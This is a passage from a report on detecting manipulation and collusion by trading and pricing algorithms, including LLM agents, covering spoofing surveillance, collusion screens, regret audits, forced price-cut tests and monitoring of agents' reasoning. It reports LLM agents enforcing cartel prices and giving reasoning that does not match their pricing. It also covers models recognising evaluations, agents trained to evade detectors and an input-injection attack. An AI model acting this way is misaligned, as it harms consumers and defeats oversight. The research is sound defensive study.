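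Training time makes it hard to treat the petrol study as confirmation of the simulations. Calvano and colleagues' programs averaged 850,000 rounds, which would take a petrol station more than 230 years at ten price changes a day. The stations' software had been widely available for only three years when the first draft of the German study came out in July 2020. If that software did learn to collude, it must have learned in some other way.

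The software may train on past prices, sales and costs before it sets any prices, then keep updating as new data arrive, as Clark and Ershov describe. This saves time, but past data can't show how a rival would respond to a price that nobody has tried. Alternatively, the designers may have written the important rules themselves. The petrol study and the simulations both find higher prices, but perhaps for different reasons.

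The simulations also mostly leave out people. In Normann and colleagues' laboratory market, participants decided at the start of each series of rounds whether to adopt a pricing program that colluded when it played against itself. The researchers varied how much control participants had to give up to use it. They found only limited evidence that the program led to more collusion. Participants repeatedly overrode its prices, and some undercut prices set by a rival's program, which discouraged others from adopting it.

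Most firms in the British survey use agents to advise people, so this setting resembles their practice more closely than a market of unsupervised programs does. But the petrol software's suppliers say that most of their customers let it run without intervening, and a person who approves every recommendation without checking it will also do little to break up a cartel. Normann and colleagues suggest that their result may be a lower bound on the risk, because firms that expected a program to collude profitably would be more likely to adopt it.

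Goldstein expects people to remain in financial markets because they have information that algorithms lack. Goldstein and co-authors are studying markets where people and agents trade together. Such mixed markets may be a better guide to the next few years than markets with only Q-learners.

LLM agents pose another problem for Goldstein's argument because they may be able to tell when they are in an experiment. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and co-authors asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people. Market experiments contain many clues that they are experiments, such as the five identical sellers in Agrawal and colleagues' auction, who traded an unnamed metal that cost each of them exactly $80.

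A model that suspects it is being tested could behave more carefully than it would in real use, so the experiment would understate the danger. The experiment could also overstate the danger if the model treats the market as a game and fixes prices because no real customer would pay them. Researchers could check for these effects by running the same market twice, once with artificial details and once with a realistic company, product and sales history. If the agents collude equally often in both, it is less likely that they acted as they did because they recognized the test.

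Real deployments can also go wrong in ways that market experiments don't cover. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) refers to recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. The Bank applies its main lesson to cyber and operational risk, not to trading. But a firm that relies on an agent's good behaviour in a simulated market is also relying on the agent to stay within the limits assumed in the simulation.

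## Detecting manipulation and collusion from market records

An exchange keeps every message that traders send it, and its records show each order's price, size, side and time, every cancellation and trade, and the account responsible. Outsiders usually have less data. Aldridge describes a study of the London Stock Exchange that used these messages to measure races between fast traders, because losing orders don't appear in ordinary trade data. A spoofer's false orders don't trade either, so a list of trades won't show them.

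Market records don't include the code, table or prompt behind an order, the goal the owner set, or anything an LLM agent wrote to itself before trading. Regulators can demand more from a firm they suspect, but Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, point out that regulators often have limited access to algorithms, training data and market information. Records also cover only situations that arose. If two sellers never cut their prices, the records don't show how either would have responded to a cut.

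### How surveillance flags spoofing

Take the earlier spoofer, who enters false orders to buy 8,000 shares in order to sell 1,000. Surveillance software can look for three signs.

The first is the cancellation rate. This account cancelled 8,000 of the 9,000 shares it ordered, or 89%. That means little by itself, because market makers also cancel most of their orders.

The software can also track order imbalance, which jumped from 0 to 0.67 when the false orders arrived and fell back when they left. An account that repeatedly causes such swings is worth examining more closely.

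The strongest sign of spoofing is a trade just before the trader cancels orders on the opposite side. The spoofer sold while its buy orders were still open, then cancelled them. An honest market maker may also cancel its bid after selling to an eager buyer, because it suspects good news. But it usually enters a higher bid instead, and its buy and sell orders are similar in size, whereas the spoofer's were eight to one.

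Li and colleagues count an episode on their virtual exchange as spoofing only if the trader cancels the false order after the order book or another trader has responded to it. Software can check the response and the cancellation, but it has to infer the trader's intention.

A spoofer can also place false orders in one market and profit in another, for example by pushing up a futures price to sell a related fund for more. Neither exchange sees the whole scheme. *Trading desks urged to bolster cross-market surveillance* (Haque, 2026) reports that AI could help track abuse across instruments and venues.

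### Schemes that nobody has described

Detection rules based on past cases can miss manipulation and collusion that work differently. The planning speculators in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulation did not need false orders, so a search for suspicious cancellations would have missed them. Byrd's learning agent influenced a rival through social media posts, which exchanges do not record. People can also train a trading agent to avoid a detector they know about. Studies cited in *TradeGauntlet* (2026) examine this problem.

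Machine learning can replace hand-written rules in two ways. A supervised detector learns from examples labelled as manipulative or honest, so, like hand-written rules, it depends on known schemes. An anomaly detector learns what ordinary trading looks like and flags whatever doesn't fit. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) cites several detectors based on autoencoders, networks that compress data and then try to reconstruct it. If an autoencoder was trained on ordinary trading, a poor reconstruction suggests something unusual. This method could catch a new scheme, but it would also flag trading prompted by a takeover rumour or a new, legal trading strategy.

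Recent studies have tested detectors on order data from Canada and Taiwan, and on cases that authorities prosecuted. The studies' error rates measure different things because their labels come from different sources.

| Source of labels | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecuted cases | Real manipulation, with evidence of intent | Only schemes that authorities found and could prove |
| Simulated manipulators | The researcher knows which orders were false | The market and the scheme may be unrealistic |
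| People reviewing records | Can cover schemes that never reached court | Reviewers can agree and still be wrong |

*TradeGauntlet* fits its simulated market's price response to Nasdaq data but has no outside labels of manipulation, which is the weakness in the second row. Li and colleagues used human reviewers, two of whom independently screened 576 rounds for relevant records and agreed on 563. However, these reviewers could read the agents' private messages, which an exchange normally can't.

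Missing labels can make a good detector look bad. Suppose a test set contains 100 prosecuted schemes and 100 undetected ones that researchers labelled honest. A perfect detector flags all 200, and the test counts half of its alerts as mistakes, while a detector that recognizes only the prosecuted schemes gets a perfect score.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a detector with low error rates can produce mostly false alerts, because manipulation is rare. Suppose an exchange records a million order episodes, of which 100 are manipulative, and its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would produce 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones.

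| | Manipulative | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are real, or about 1 in 112. An investigator who spent ten minutes on each would need 42 working weeks to review them all.

Reducing false alarms raises the share of alerts that are real far more than catching more manipulation does. Even if the detector caught all 100 cases, fewer than 1 in 100 alerts would be real. If it instead wrongly flagged only 0.01% of ordinary episodes, there would be about 100 false alerts, and nearly half of all alerts would be real.

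A second check could have much the same effect. If it kept 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones, 81 real and about 100 false alerts would remain. This works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the first check wrongly flags a busy market maker, the second may flag it for the same reason.

Investigators can also group alerts by account. An honest account with 1,000 episodes would average ten false alerts, so 200 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The account might still be running an unusual but honest strategy, so investigators would want to compare it with others in the same business. Grouping should work well against an agent that has stopped learning, since it will repeat a profitable sequence whenever the same situation recurs.

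### Screens for collusion

Economists call a statistical search for suspicious markets a screen. Joseph Harrington surveyed the approach in a 2008 chapter, *Detecting Cartels*. Common screens test for high margins, rigid prices and sudden breaks in behaviour.

Margins are an obvious place to start because cartels exist to raise them. Prices may become rigid because members find it hard to agree on each change, and because an innocent price cut could look like cheating. A break in the pricing pattern may mark the start or collapse of a cartel.

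Each sign has innocent explanations. A popular product can have high margins, and prices may not move because costs haven't. A break, like those in the German petrol study, shows when behaviour changed but not why. Rigid prices may also be a less useful sign when software sets them, because two agents can adjust their prices every hour as costs change and still keep a cartel's margin. Green and Porter's cartel doesn't have rigid prices either, since it regularly falls into price wars.

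Experiments by Tran and Yu show that a measure of collusion based only on outcomes can be very misleading. They put two copies of a small language model, Qwen3-8B, into the Kyle market and varied how much the noise traders ordered. More noise hides informed orders better, so competing traders should trade more. With its reasoning mode switched off, the model hardly responded. In the last column, 0 means competition and 1 means a cartel.

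| Standard deviation of noise orders | Intensity if traders compete | Intensity in a cartel | Intensity the models chose | Collusion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.80 | −5.10 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.91 | −1.16 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 1.37 |

A collusion screen would have found reckless competition in the first market and behavior more extreme than a cartel's in the last. Yet the agents followed nearly the same rule in both, and that rule depended little on the market they were in.

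Programs that cannot punish a rival can also produce high prices, as in the work on simple learning algorithms cited in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026). Two markets with the same price record can also differ in whether anyone would enforce the high price. Tran and Yu trained small language models against different scripted rivals, then paired each model with a copy of itself. Two of the resulting pairs charged twice their cost in nearly every round and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. When the researchers forced a 10% price cut, neither seller reacted in one pair, while in the other the rival matched the cut in full. Nobody could have detected this difference from the original prices, because they hardly moved.

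When prices move, a regression like Fish and colleagues' can test whether sellers cut their prices after rivals do. But Tran and Yu found the same kind of pattern with a short-sighted agent, which had no reason to punish rivals for the sake of later profits. Screens are better for choosing which markets to investigate than for deciding whether firms colluded.

### The regret audit

A regret audit checks whether a seller could have earned more by charging different prices, given what its rivals actually did. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose that regulators could require pricing algorithms to keep passing this audit.

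The auditor takes each price the seller used and finds the single replacement that would have earned the most over the rounds with that price. The average gain per round from making all these replacements is the seller's calibrated regret:

regret = the largest possible value of (1/T) × the sum over all rounds of [profit at the replacement price − profit at the actual price]

T is the number of rounds. Each price the seller used can have its own replacement, but that replacement must be the same every time the price appears.

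Suppose a shop buys kettles for $20 and sells them for either $40 or $35, while its rival always charges $40. At $40 the shop sells 10 a day and earns $200. At $35 it sells 18 and earns $270. Over 1,000 days, it charged $40 on 800 days and $35 on 200. Replacing $40 with $35 would have earned $70 more on each of the 800 days, an average of $56 a day over all 1,000 days. Replacing $35 with $40 would have earned less, so the shop's regret is $56 a day.

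The audit's calculation deliberately leaves out retaliation. The rival might have responded to more days at $35 by cutting its own price, and the shop might have ended up worse off. But a seller that passes up an immediate gain because it fears retaliation is doing what tacit collusion requires, and the audit counts that forgone gain as regret. The gain corresponds to D − C in the earlier condition for a stable cartel, the one-round gain from cheating. A competing seller has already taken such gains, so its regret is low.

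Hartline and colleagues use an example to show why the audit must consider each price separately. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose both sellers charge 0.66, except that the first can recognize buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and charges them 0.30. No single price for everyone would have earned the first seller more, so it would pass an audit that tried only single prices. The calibrated audit considers each price separately, so it finds that the seller would earn about 8% more from the other buyers by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66.

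*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that, in one simple market, some learning agents meet the single-price standard and still reach arbitrarily high prices.

#### What data the audit needs

An auditor has to estimate what a seller would have sold at a price it didn't charge. The 2024 method does this using the randomness in the seller's pricing algorithm. For each round, it needs the price, the quantity sold, and the probability that the algorithm would have picked each possible price. If a seller charges $35 on a random fifth of days, the auditor gives each of those days five times its normal weight, so that together they represent the whole period.

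That version requires the seller to charge every possible price with some probability, including prices it considers foolish. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement. For a price the seller never tries, its method assumes the highest sales consistent with the data. A higher price shouldn't sell more than a lower one, so sales at an untried $38 could be as high as sales at $35. This gives the highest regret the seller could plausibly have, and the seller passes if even that is low. A seller that tries too few prices therefore risks failing because it can't show that it competes.

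The audit also needs a lot of data. The papers give a number of rounds that is enough to separate regret below r from regret above 2r:

T = 2 × ln(2k² / α) × (k × highest price / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, α is the accepted chance of error, and π is the smallest probability with which the seller picks any price it uses. If a seller has two prices and charges each at least 10% of the time, α is 5%, and r is 5% of the highest price, the formula gives almost two million rounds, or 224 years at one price an hour. This is a worst-case guarantee, and an audit might work with fewer rounds. Hartline and colleagues describe the method as best suited to online markets with very frequent transactions.

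#### What a pass or a fail means

If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks towards zero at its true cost, the sellers can't be keeping prices above the competitive level. The papers define that level using correlated equilibrium, a broader version of Nash equilibrium that lets sellers respond to shared information. A pass by only one seller is much weaker evidence of competitive pricing, because its rival may be keeping prices high.

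The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's true cost, so it passes a seller whose regret is low for at least one plausible cost. This is a serious weakness. If the kettle shop had paid $30 per kettle instead of $20, it would have earned $100 a day at a price of $40 and $90 at $35. Its regret would fall from $56 to $2 a day, and $40 would look like a sensible competitive price.

Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. Two Q-learning programs with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, well above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. The first program's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. If the audit required regret below 0.006, the program would fail if the auditor knew its cost but pass if the auditor considered 0.3 plausible. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating what costs are reasonable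 in the industry and requiring pricing software from outside suppliers to log the costs that users enter.

Failing the audit doesn't prove collusion either. Those programs had no memory of past prices, so they couldn't have punished a rival, and their high prices came from inaccurate estimates. A seller that never optimizes its prices would also fail. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good pricing algorithms are readily available and a business has little reason to use a bad one. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop high prices, but a failed audit can't show why the seller passed up profit.

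A pass also applies only to the period the data cover, because a program that competed last year may behave differently against a new rival. Regulators could instead approve a list of safe algorithms, but *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that sellers may use many others.

Tran and Yu also cite a 2026 study by Mason Nakamura and co-authors that uses regret to audit collusion in systems where agents are supposed to work together. Its results therefore don't carry over directly to competing sellers.

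### Who is behind the orders

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an audit of one agent at a time can miss coordination that is visible only across agents. Investigators therefore need to know which accounts are linked, whether by a shared owner, software supplier or language model.

Xu and colleagues studied shared ownership in an auction for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Bids are public and bidders keep persistent identities, but one operator can lawfully run several. On one day, 40 identities took part. The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each bidder's share of leading bids. The index was 0.066 when they counted each identity separately, equivalent to about 15 bidders with equal shares. It rose to 0.228, equivalent to about four, when they grouped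 the identities into 23 known operators.

Xu and colleagues used bidding patterns alone to identify bidders that shared an operator. They removed the part of each bid that public information could explain and measured the correlation between the remainders. With a correlation cut-off of 0.80, the method found 23 of 24 pairs known to share an operator and wrongly flagged about 5% of the other pairs. These error rates are low, but the 24 pairs came from only six operators, and the labels covered only half of the bidders.

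A shared language model leaves a much fainter trace. In a separate experiment, agents built from 20 models, each given three different prompts, bid in 200 rounds. The unexplained parts of their bids had an average correlation of 0.053 when two agents used the same model and almost exactly zero when they used different ones. Over 200 rounds, chance typically moves the correlation between two unrelated agents by about 0.07, so the effect is too small to show whether a particular pair shares a model. The effect disappeared at higher randomness settings.

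Such faint links are even harder to find in real markets. In the Ethereum auction, 5% of the pairs with no known common operator had correlations above a threshold that ranged from 0.50 to 0.81, depending on how strictly the researchers removed possible links. Collecting more data doesn't help, because these correlations are real and may have lawful causes. Xu and colleagues conclude that regulators should count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to tell conspiracy from lawful shared operation.

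Labels that identify algorithms and AI agents could supply some of the missing information. The European Union's MiFID II rules already require trading venues to identify algorithmic orders and the algorithms behind them. For AI agents more generally, Li and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Alan Chan and co-authors for identifiers and activity logs. Aldridge notes that technical standards for agent identity now exist.

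A useful label on an AI agent's orders would name the operator, the model and its version. If 50 accounts bought at the same moment, an investigator could then check whether they were all using the same model and whether it had just been updated. But a label wouldn't reveal the agent's instructions or memory, and manipulators have good reason to omit it. An exchange can refuse unlabelled orders from its members, but it can't easily tell whether a person or an agent is placing orders through an ordinary customer's account.

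### What regulators are building

Regulators have begun to use AI themselves, partly because they lack staff. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reported in July that agencies with hiring problems, including Britain's FCA, were building their own agents. In a draft speech for 22 October, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said that agents could help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while human specialists would still make the difficult judgments. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*, the FCA was still considering using agents in this way.

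Michael Selig, chairman of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, said that the agency was building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). The executive directors of the EU's securities and anti-money-laundering authorities discussed their own plans, and the obstacles to them, at an event in Paris (Paperjam, *L’IA bouscule à son tour les régulateurs financiers européens*). Davis (2026) reported on 4 December that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communications (*Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*).

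Case review is a sensible use for an agent because so many alerts are false. An agent could go through the 10,089 alerts in the earlier example far faster than a person. But it would act as a second detector, so the regulator would need to know how many real cases it dismisses. It may also read messages that suspects wrote, so a manipulator could try to mislead it, much as false news misled Wang and Saxena's trading agent.

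Monitoring communications would help detect agents that arrange prices in a chat channel, as in lechmazur's auctions, but not programs like those Calvano and colleagues studied, which never exchange messages.

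## Detecting collusion by testing the agent itself

Price records show only how sellers responded to price cuts that happened. Someone who can run copies of the sellers' agents can test other cuts by making one agent lower its price and watching the other. Calvano and colleagues did this with their Q-learning programs. Tran and Yu have since used the idea to build an audit that also works on LLM agents, whose choices are partly random.

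### One price cut in a copied market

Suppose two firms in Calvano and colleagues' market both charge 1.81, a little below the cartel price of 1.92. Tran and Yu copy the whole market, including each agent's history and notes. In the copy, they force one firm to cut its price by 10%, to 1.63, for one round. They then compare what the other firm charges in the copy and in the unchanged original.

In the original, the other firm keeps charging 1.81. The table lists three prices it might charge next in the copy. The last column shows what the cheating firm gains over two rounds, as a share of one round's competitive profit, if it goes straight back to 1.81.

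| Other firm's next price | Response per unit of the cut | What the firm is doing | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.81 | 0 | Ignoring its rival | +18% |
| 1.73 | 0.43 | Adjusting only as far as its short-run profit requires | 0% |
| 1.63 | 1 | Matching the cut in full | −24% |

The cheating firm earns 0.368 in the round when it cuts its price, up from 0.328. If it then returns to a price of 1.81 while its rival charges 1.63, it earns only 0.230, so it loses more than twice what it gained.

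An unprofitable cut doesn't prove punishment, because cheating gains nothing in the second row either. So Tran and Yu look mainly at the size of the response. They call the response enforcement when it is larger than the short-run adjustment and cheating is unprofitable, whatever rule produces the response.

An LLM agent might charge a different price in the copy just by chance. To prevent this, Tran and Yu give both markets the same random seeds, so the agents' answers should stay identical until the forced cut changes what they read. They checked this by running copies without any cut. Models that they ran on their own computers placed identical orders in 94 to 98% of calls, while a model accessed through OpenAI's service, which doesn't guarantee that seeds work, did so in 23 to 45%. These mismatches make the results noisier but don't bias them.

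### Controls against misreading the response

Tran and Yu also run placebos, agents that can't collude. Some trade without a rival, and others are told that only the current round's profit counts. The open model Qwen3-32B answered a rival's most profitable cut with a cut 0.51 times as large, which is more than was justified by short-run profit. But the version told to count only the current round's profit responded almost as strongly, at 0.48, so a wish to protect later profits can't explain the response.

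Changing the scale of a market can show whether a firm follows a fixed rule. If every cost and price is ten times higher, as after a change of currency, a firm that understands its market will charge ten times as much, whether it colludes or competes. A firm that always charges its cost plus 0.50 is close to the competitive markup of 0.47 when its cost is 1, but far below the competitive markup of 4.73 when its cost is 10. In the Kyle market, Tran and Yu vary the noise traders' orders for the same purpose.

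The audit also has to detect agents that are known to punish. Sellers running on Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer any price cut with a round at the competitive price, responded by 1.72 per unit. Traders instructed to punish also responded clearly when they could see each other's trades, raising their intensity by 0.34. When they could see only the total of all orders, the measured response fell to 0.06, too little to distinguish from zero. Random orders also kept triggering punishment when nobody had cheated. A negative result from this audit is therefore weak evidence that agents in an anonymous market don't punish.

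### Q-learners punish in pricing but not in trading

The audit confirms Calvano and colleagues' main finding. When one Q-learning program cut its price, the other cut its own by 1.3 times as much in the next round, and the first program lost money by undercutting.

However, the programs responded the same way when Tran and Yu forced one of them to *raise* its price. The rival cut its own price by 1.26 times the increase, although the increase could only have helped it. The programs had learned to react to any departure from their routine, which still deters cheating but looks less like a deliberate threat. Short-sighted Q-learners showed no clear response in either direction.

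In trading, Q-learners restrained their orders by 86% of the difference between the competitive and cartel levels, but when one trader was forced to deviate, the others did not react. The deviating trader gained 23% of a round's competitive profit. The restraint came from the bias against large orders that Dou and colleagues described, and it disappeared when Tran and Yu updated the estimates for every possible order after each round.

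Tran and Yu also tried a market with little noise, where Dou and colleagues had found that rivals punished cheating. The rival did respond to cheating there, but too weakly to make it unprofitable. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Tran and Yu's programs used a learning rate of 0.15, and Dou and colleagues' programs colluded much less at 0.1 than at 0.01.

### What small language models learn from their rivals

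Most of Tran and Yu's experiments use small LLMs trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that led to high profits. The main one, Qwen3-0.6B, has 0.6 billion parameters. Before training, it charged far more than a cartel would, earned 13% of the competitive profit and did not respond to its rival.

They trained it against different rivals, then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The last column again gives gains as a share of one round's competitive profit.

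| Rival during training | Price the copies charge | Profit relative to competition | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 1.05 times | None | −8% |
| A seller that copies its last price | 2.00 | 1.50 times | None | +39% |
| A seller that keeps cheating (first run) | 2.00 | 1.49 times | Matches it in full | −18% |

The agent learned to charge its cost plus 0.50 when playing against a copy of itself, and it kept that markup when all prices were ten times higher. A 10% cut from 1.50 loses money only because that price is already close to the competitive one. In the Kyle market, the same kind of training taught the model to order exactly as many units as the number given for the asset's value. At one level of noise trading, this earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel would earn, so a screen for high profits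 would have flagged it. But the agent ordered the same amount when it had no rival.

The seller in the second row plays tit-for-tat. If the agent cuts its price, it wins customers for one round, and then the seller makes an equal cut, so the agent learned to keep its price high. It never met a rival that cut first, so it never learned how to respond to one. When two such agents meet, each keeps its price high even though the other wouldn't respond to a cut. This happened in all three runs.

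The cheating seller in the third row charges the cartel price but, from the third round on, cuts it by 10 to 25% in about half of the rounds. The agent can stop this only by starting a price war, in which it answers a cut with a price at least 0.1 below both the competitive price and the cheating price. The seller then keeps to the cartel price for ten rounds. The agent never learned to do this. Instead, it learned to exploit the seller by matching its last price, which is immediately profitable because the seller has usually raised its price again by then. When two copies of this agent play each other, the same habit makes them match each other's cuts, which can make cutting unprofitable and so sustain a cartel.

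Copies of the agent enforced high prices in four of nine runs, though only narrowly in two of those. In three other runs, prices stayed high but a 10% price cut was profitable. In the remaining two, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below. With so few runs, the true rate of enforcement could be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

The enforcement is weak even where it exists. When both firms charge 2.00, a firm that cuts its price by 10% gains 39.5% of a round's competitive profit, and its rival's matching cut costs it 43.4% a round later. If the two firms then keep taking turns charging the lower price, cheating loses money only when the discount factor is above 0.395/0.434, or 0.91. A grim trigger in the Kyle market requires only 0.53. Cuts of 20% lost money, but cuts of 2% or 5% were generally profitable even though the rival matched them, partly because 2.00 is above the cartel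 price, so a slightly lower price is more profitable for both firms.

Tran and Yu also put one agent of each type in the same market. Both charged 2.00. When the agent that had trained against tit-for-tat cut its price, the other matched the cut, and the first agent lost 49% of a round's competitive profit. When the second agent cut its price instead, the first did not respond, and the second gained 40%. A competition authority could use such a test to find out which firm's software is holding prices up.

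The agents seem to have missed the price war because they hardly ever tried it. In each run they responded to a cheat about 40,000 times, and only 5 to 23 of those responses were price wars, although an early war would have earned more than matching, by roughly one round's competitive profit. Tran and Yu then replaced one response in ten with a price war during training. The agents learned to fight in all four runs, but in three runs their copies did so only in situations like those where the researchers had forced it. Q-learners, which try every price at random, discovered the price war without help in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed thirty times as much experience. A language model that doesn't learn to punish may therefore not have discovered punishment yet.

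### One prompted model that punishes

Tran and Yu also tested LLM agents guided only by a prompt. Of the nine that set prices, the only one that punished a rival's price cut was GPT-5.2 with Fish and colleagues' cautious prompt and a high level of reasoning. When the rival cut its price by 10%, the agent lowered its own price by 1.01 for each unit of the rival's cut, while 0.37 would have maximized its short-run profit.

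In one session both firms settled at 1.81, the price in the example above, and one agent wrote in its plan of "preserving the stable $1.81 focal equilibrium". Tran and Yu rebuilt that session with the same prices and plans but told the agents that only the current round's profit counted. The response fell to 0.40, about the size of a short-run adjustment. The written plan still included matching cuts, but the agent followed it only when future profits mattered. This is strong evidence of enforcement, although it comes from four forced cuts in one session, which the researchers chose for its high prices.

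GPT-5.2's willingness to punish didn't reliably produce a cartel. Only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and its average profit, 1.14 times the competitive level, wasn't clearly higher than competition would produce.

None of the LLM traders punished unless their prompts told them to. Tran and Yu ran 24 tests in which traders could see each other's orders, and no response was significantly above zero. Across all 140 tests of traders, two responses were significantly above zero, about as many as would be expected by chance.

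These results weaken some earlier claims of collusion and support others. A short-sighted gpt-oss-20b, which had no reason to punish, produced a link between rivals' prices twice as strong as the one Fish and colleagues found with GPT-4. GPT-4 may still have punished, since Tran and Yu didn't test it, and the GPT-5.2 result shows that Fish and colleagues were right to worry about prompted models. Lin and colleagues' experiments with divided markets and Agrawal and colleagues' auctions also lack a forced deviation test, so they show what agents did but not what would have happened to an agent that deviated.

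The remedy depends on whether anyone enforces the high price. A competitor could undercut two firms that each follow a fixed markup, but it would gain little from undercutting firms that match every cut. With GPT-5.2, changing one sentence of the objective was enough to stop it from punishing price cuts.

Tran and Yu acknowledge several limits. The models they trained had at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones might learn strategies that these did not. Both markets are simplified, without an order book or many products. The forced cuts last one round, so the test would miss an agent that overlooks a single cut but punishes repeated ones. They did not test other companies' frontier models in this way, or any agents with tools.

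The biggest practical obstacle is that the test requires copying the market, and nobody can copy a live stock exchange together with every firm's agents. Tran and Yu suggest auditing a deployed agent in a replica of its market or comparing deviations across similar real markets. In a replica, an LLM agent might notice that it is being tested, and the result would depend on how closely the other traders resemble real ones.

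### Reading what agents write

A regulator might try to detect collusion by reading the reasoning that LLM agents write out. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, examined how well that reasoning matches behaviour. They tested nine models in Calvano and colleagues' two-seller market, with both sellers running on the same model, and eight of the nine in a three-seller version. The agents played for 300 rounds and reasoned step by step before choosing each price. One prompt told them to maximize long-run profit, and a second added that a lower price might attract customers.

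Lee and Park compared what the agents said with what they did in two ways. First, they had another language model list the causes and effects that each agent mentioned, for example that a rival's price affects its own sales, and used statistical tests to find which of these quantities helped to predict which others. In the table, a score of 1 for stated causes means that the two lists agree. Second, to compare intent, they used keywords to sort each round's reasoning into competitive, cooperative or neutral, and counted each price as competitive if it was below the rival's last price and cooperative if it was above. A gap of 0 means that the reasoning and the prices fell into the three groups in the same proportions.

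| Model | Collusion score, two sellers | Collusion score, three sellers | Accuracy of stated causes, two sellers | Gap in intent, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

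GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of what drove its prices but still earned more than a competitive seller would. Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded most and gave a poor account of what drove its prices, but it was fairly open about cooperating. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring an agent's reasoning can't be the only safeguard against collusion.

That conclusion is sensible, but Lee and Park go further than their experiment when they say in the paper's subtitle that such monitoring "cannot detect" collusion. They show that checking whether an agent reasons truthfully won't identify the colluders, because an agent can be truthful about keeping prices high. But they never ran a monitor that reads the reasoning and flags collusion, so they didn't measure how many cases one would miss. They also say that a regulator could have spotted coordination in the Claude models' reasoning.

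The intent measure is also rough. It counts two sellers as neutral if they charge an identical cartel price in every round. Because it compares totals, an agent could also get a perfect score by writing cooperatively in half the rounds and pricing cooperatively in the other half.

The two-seller collusion scores may be too high as well. Lee and Park's appendix gives a competitive profit of 0.183 and a cartel profit of 0.316, but the correct figures for this market are 0.223 and 0.337. Under one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged a score of 1.04, which implies a higher profit than a perfect cartel could earn. If Lee and Park used the lower figures throughout, the corrected scores would be about 0.79 for Sonnet, 0.30 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Haiku. The models would still rank in the same order. The benchmarks for three sellers look about right.

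Tran and Yu compared the agents' written threats with their behaviour. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning mode on, mentioned them in about 15% and responded to price cuts no more strongly than its short-run profit called for. A search of the responses for "price war" would have flagged GPT-5.2, but also several agents that never retaliated.

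Messages between agents can be even more misleading. When Tran and Yu gave two Qwen3-8B traders a chat channel, about 80% of the traders' messages proposed acting together, in phrases such as "Let's coordinate on buying". But traders in a Kyle market collude by trading less than competitors would, and these two traded far more, which drove the price against them both. None of their messages threatened a response to cheating.

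Ren and colleagues report that LLM monitors in ReguSim, the simulation that separates what agents say from the orders they place, relied partly on names that revealed each agent's role. Without the names, the monitors' F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of cases caught, fell by 8 to 18 points. A simple detector trained on labelled examples did better.

Written reasoning remains useful for deciding what to test. GPT-5.2's plans said that it would match price cuts, and a forced cut confirmed it.

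### Looking inside the model

If a model's words are unreliable, its internal activity might be better evidence. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers before it produces a word, and researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognize patterns in those numbers. This requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can do it only with open models.

In *Market Signal Injection*, Ren and colleagues describe one such test on pricing agents, in which a rival tried to influence an agent by changing how it presented market data. Probes could distinguish runs with this attack from runs without it, but that alone did not identify the runs with harmful prices. The probes had detected something unusual in the input, but not how the agent would respond to it. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* links internal activity to concepts such as risk aversion and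 shows that researchers can strengthen or weaken them. A similar method might find a concept of retaliation, but neither its presence nor the agent's writing about price wars would prove that the agent acts on that concept.

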